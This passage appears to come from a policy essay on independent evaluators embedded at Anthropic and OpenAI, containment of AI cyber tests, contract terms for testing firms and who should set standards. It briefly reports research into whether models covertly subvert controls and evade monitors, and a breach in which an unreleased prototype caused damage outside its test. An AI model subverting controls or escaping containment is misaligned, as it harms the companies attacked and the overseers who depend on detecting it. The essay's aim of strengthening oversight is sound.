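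In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". Anthropic has gone further towards keeping that promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six-person team has office space, company hardware and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

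METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

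OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have narrower tasks and operate under different terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Six people for a whole company |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert controls, and whether anyone would detect it | OpenAI approves which staff it may talk to |
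| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can explain publicly how restrictions affected its work, but it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that the assessors also can't read OpenAI's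 internal messages. An evaluator would want to read those messages to work out why the warnings before the July breach went no further.

Transluce is the most candid about its terms, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The six-week pilot was due to start in early December. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because an unreleased prototype did most of the damage in July. OpenAI's board safety committee will receive the unredacted findings, so someone with authority over the company will see them even if the public doesn't.

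Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both points are fair, and a pilot can reasonably start small, but Altman promised employee-like access, which these agreements don't provide.

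Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab, even with full access. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure.

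Evaluators can use AI to read more material, but the investigators of the July breach found that their own AI agents often missed key details or were overconfident. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) cites the investigation as evidence that people won't be able to counter rogue AI with more AI. That is a lot to conclude from one short investigation, but the findings do suggest that more human evaluators would be worth paying for.

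None of these arrangements appears to require an outsider's approval before a hacking test starts. Most of the work at OpenAI concerns how models behave and whether the company's monitors detect that behavior. METR's broad remit at Anthropic could include test environments, but with six people it would have to choose which ones to inspect.

Evaluators could also help establish how often containment fails. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the incidents may differ greatly in seriousness. An evaluator with access to the company's incident records could tell the public how many resembled the July incident.

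### What contracts with testing firms should specify

Contracts with outside testers have long dealt with secrecy. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* sets out the confidentiality and publication terms for its collaborations. After the breaches, OpenAI said it would also review how it identifies riskier tests, agrees on their scope and handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. The 2026 cases suggest several terms that a contract should include:

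- **Scope.** The contract should name the permitted targets and require the tester to confirm that no fictional target shares its name with a real company or website.
- **Proof of isolation.** The tester should send the developer the written result of a connection check before each test.
- **Credentials.** The tester should withdraw each run's login when the run ends.
- **Authority to stop.** Both parties should be able to end a run without the other's agreement, and someone with that authority should be on duty while it runs.
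- **Notification.** AISI detected its incident on 28 July but told OpenAI about its model's part in it on 3 August, six days later. A 72-hour deadline would have brought that forward to 31 July. The tester should also have to warn other clients that use the same environment.
- **Records.** The tester should keep complete logs for at least a year. Anthropic found its January breach only because it still had the transcripts in August.

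A contract should also say who compensates an outsider for damage. If only the testing firm is liable, it may be too small to pay, and the developer has less reason to check its work. Making both liable to the victim, and letting them divide the cost afterwards, would give each a reason to check the other.

These terms shouldn't be so strict that only a few wealthy firms can accept them, because developers would then have to share testers, as they did with Irregular. A developer could reduce the burden by lending smaller firms a test environment that it has already checked. However, testers who rely on the developer's machines are less independent.

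### Who should write the standard?

The signatories of October's open letter want an international body to write standards for connected testing. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a public-private body. Irregular is preparing a white paper on containment and secure cyber testing, and OpenAI plans to take part.

The main objection is that industry would write its own rules, and the white paper illustrates both sides of it. Irregular knows better than almost anyone how such an environment can fail, and a standard written without that knowledge could miss obvious faults. But Irregular would also benefit from a standard that makes its past mistakes look normal, and its clients would benefit from one that costs them little. The largest developers might prefer expensive requirements that smaller competitors couldn't meet, so industry influence could make a standard too strict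 as well as too weak.

American stockbroking is a partial precedent for Hassabis's approach. FINRA, a private body, writes and enforces many of the rules for brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and approves most of its rules. In a similar containment body, engineers from the labs could advise on methods while public officials decide when a control becomes compulsory and what counts as passing. Companies that might be victims, such as Hugging Face, should also have a vote. Unless a public authority can reject its rules, such a body would be hard to distinguish from the Frontier Model Forum.

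One argument for an international body is that a model tested in one country can attack a company in another. But governments would first have to agree on its membership, funding and powers, which could be slow. The European Union's technology chief also seems to see little need for one.

Existing institutions could start sooner by publishing a short containment standard, which they could hand to a permanent body if governments later create one. CAISI has the replies to its request for input on agents, AISI has a toolkit and experience from a failure of its own, and NAAIMES is already an international network of testers.

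Someone has to pay the evaluators who check compliance, whoever writes the standard. Transluce accepts computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI for its pilot, but no other payment. This protects its independence but would be hard to sustain at every developer every year. An evaluator that a developer chooses and pays directly has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. Developers could instead pay a fee to the standards body, which would choose and assign the evaluators.
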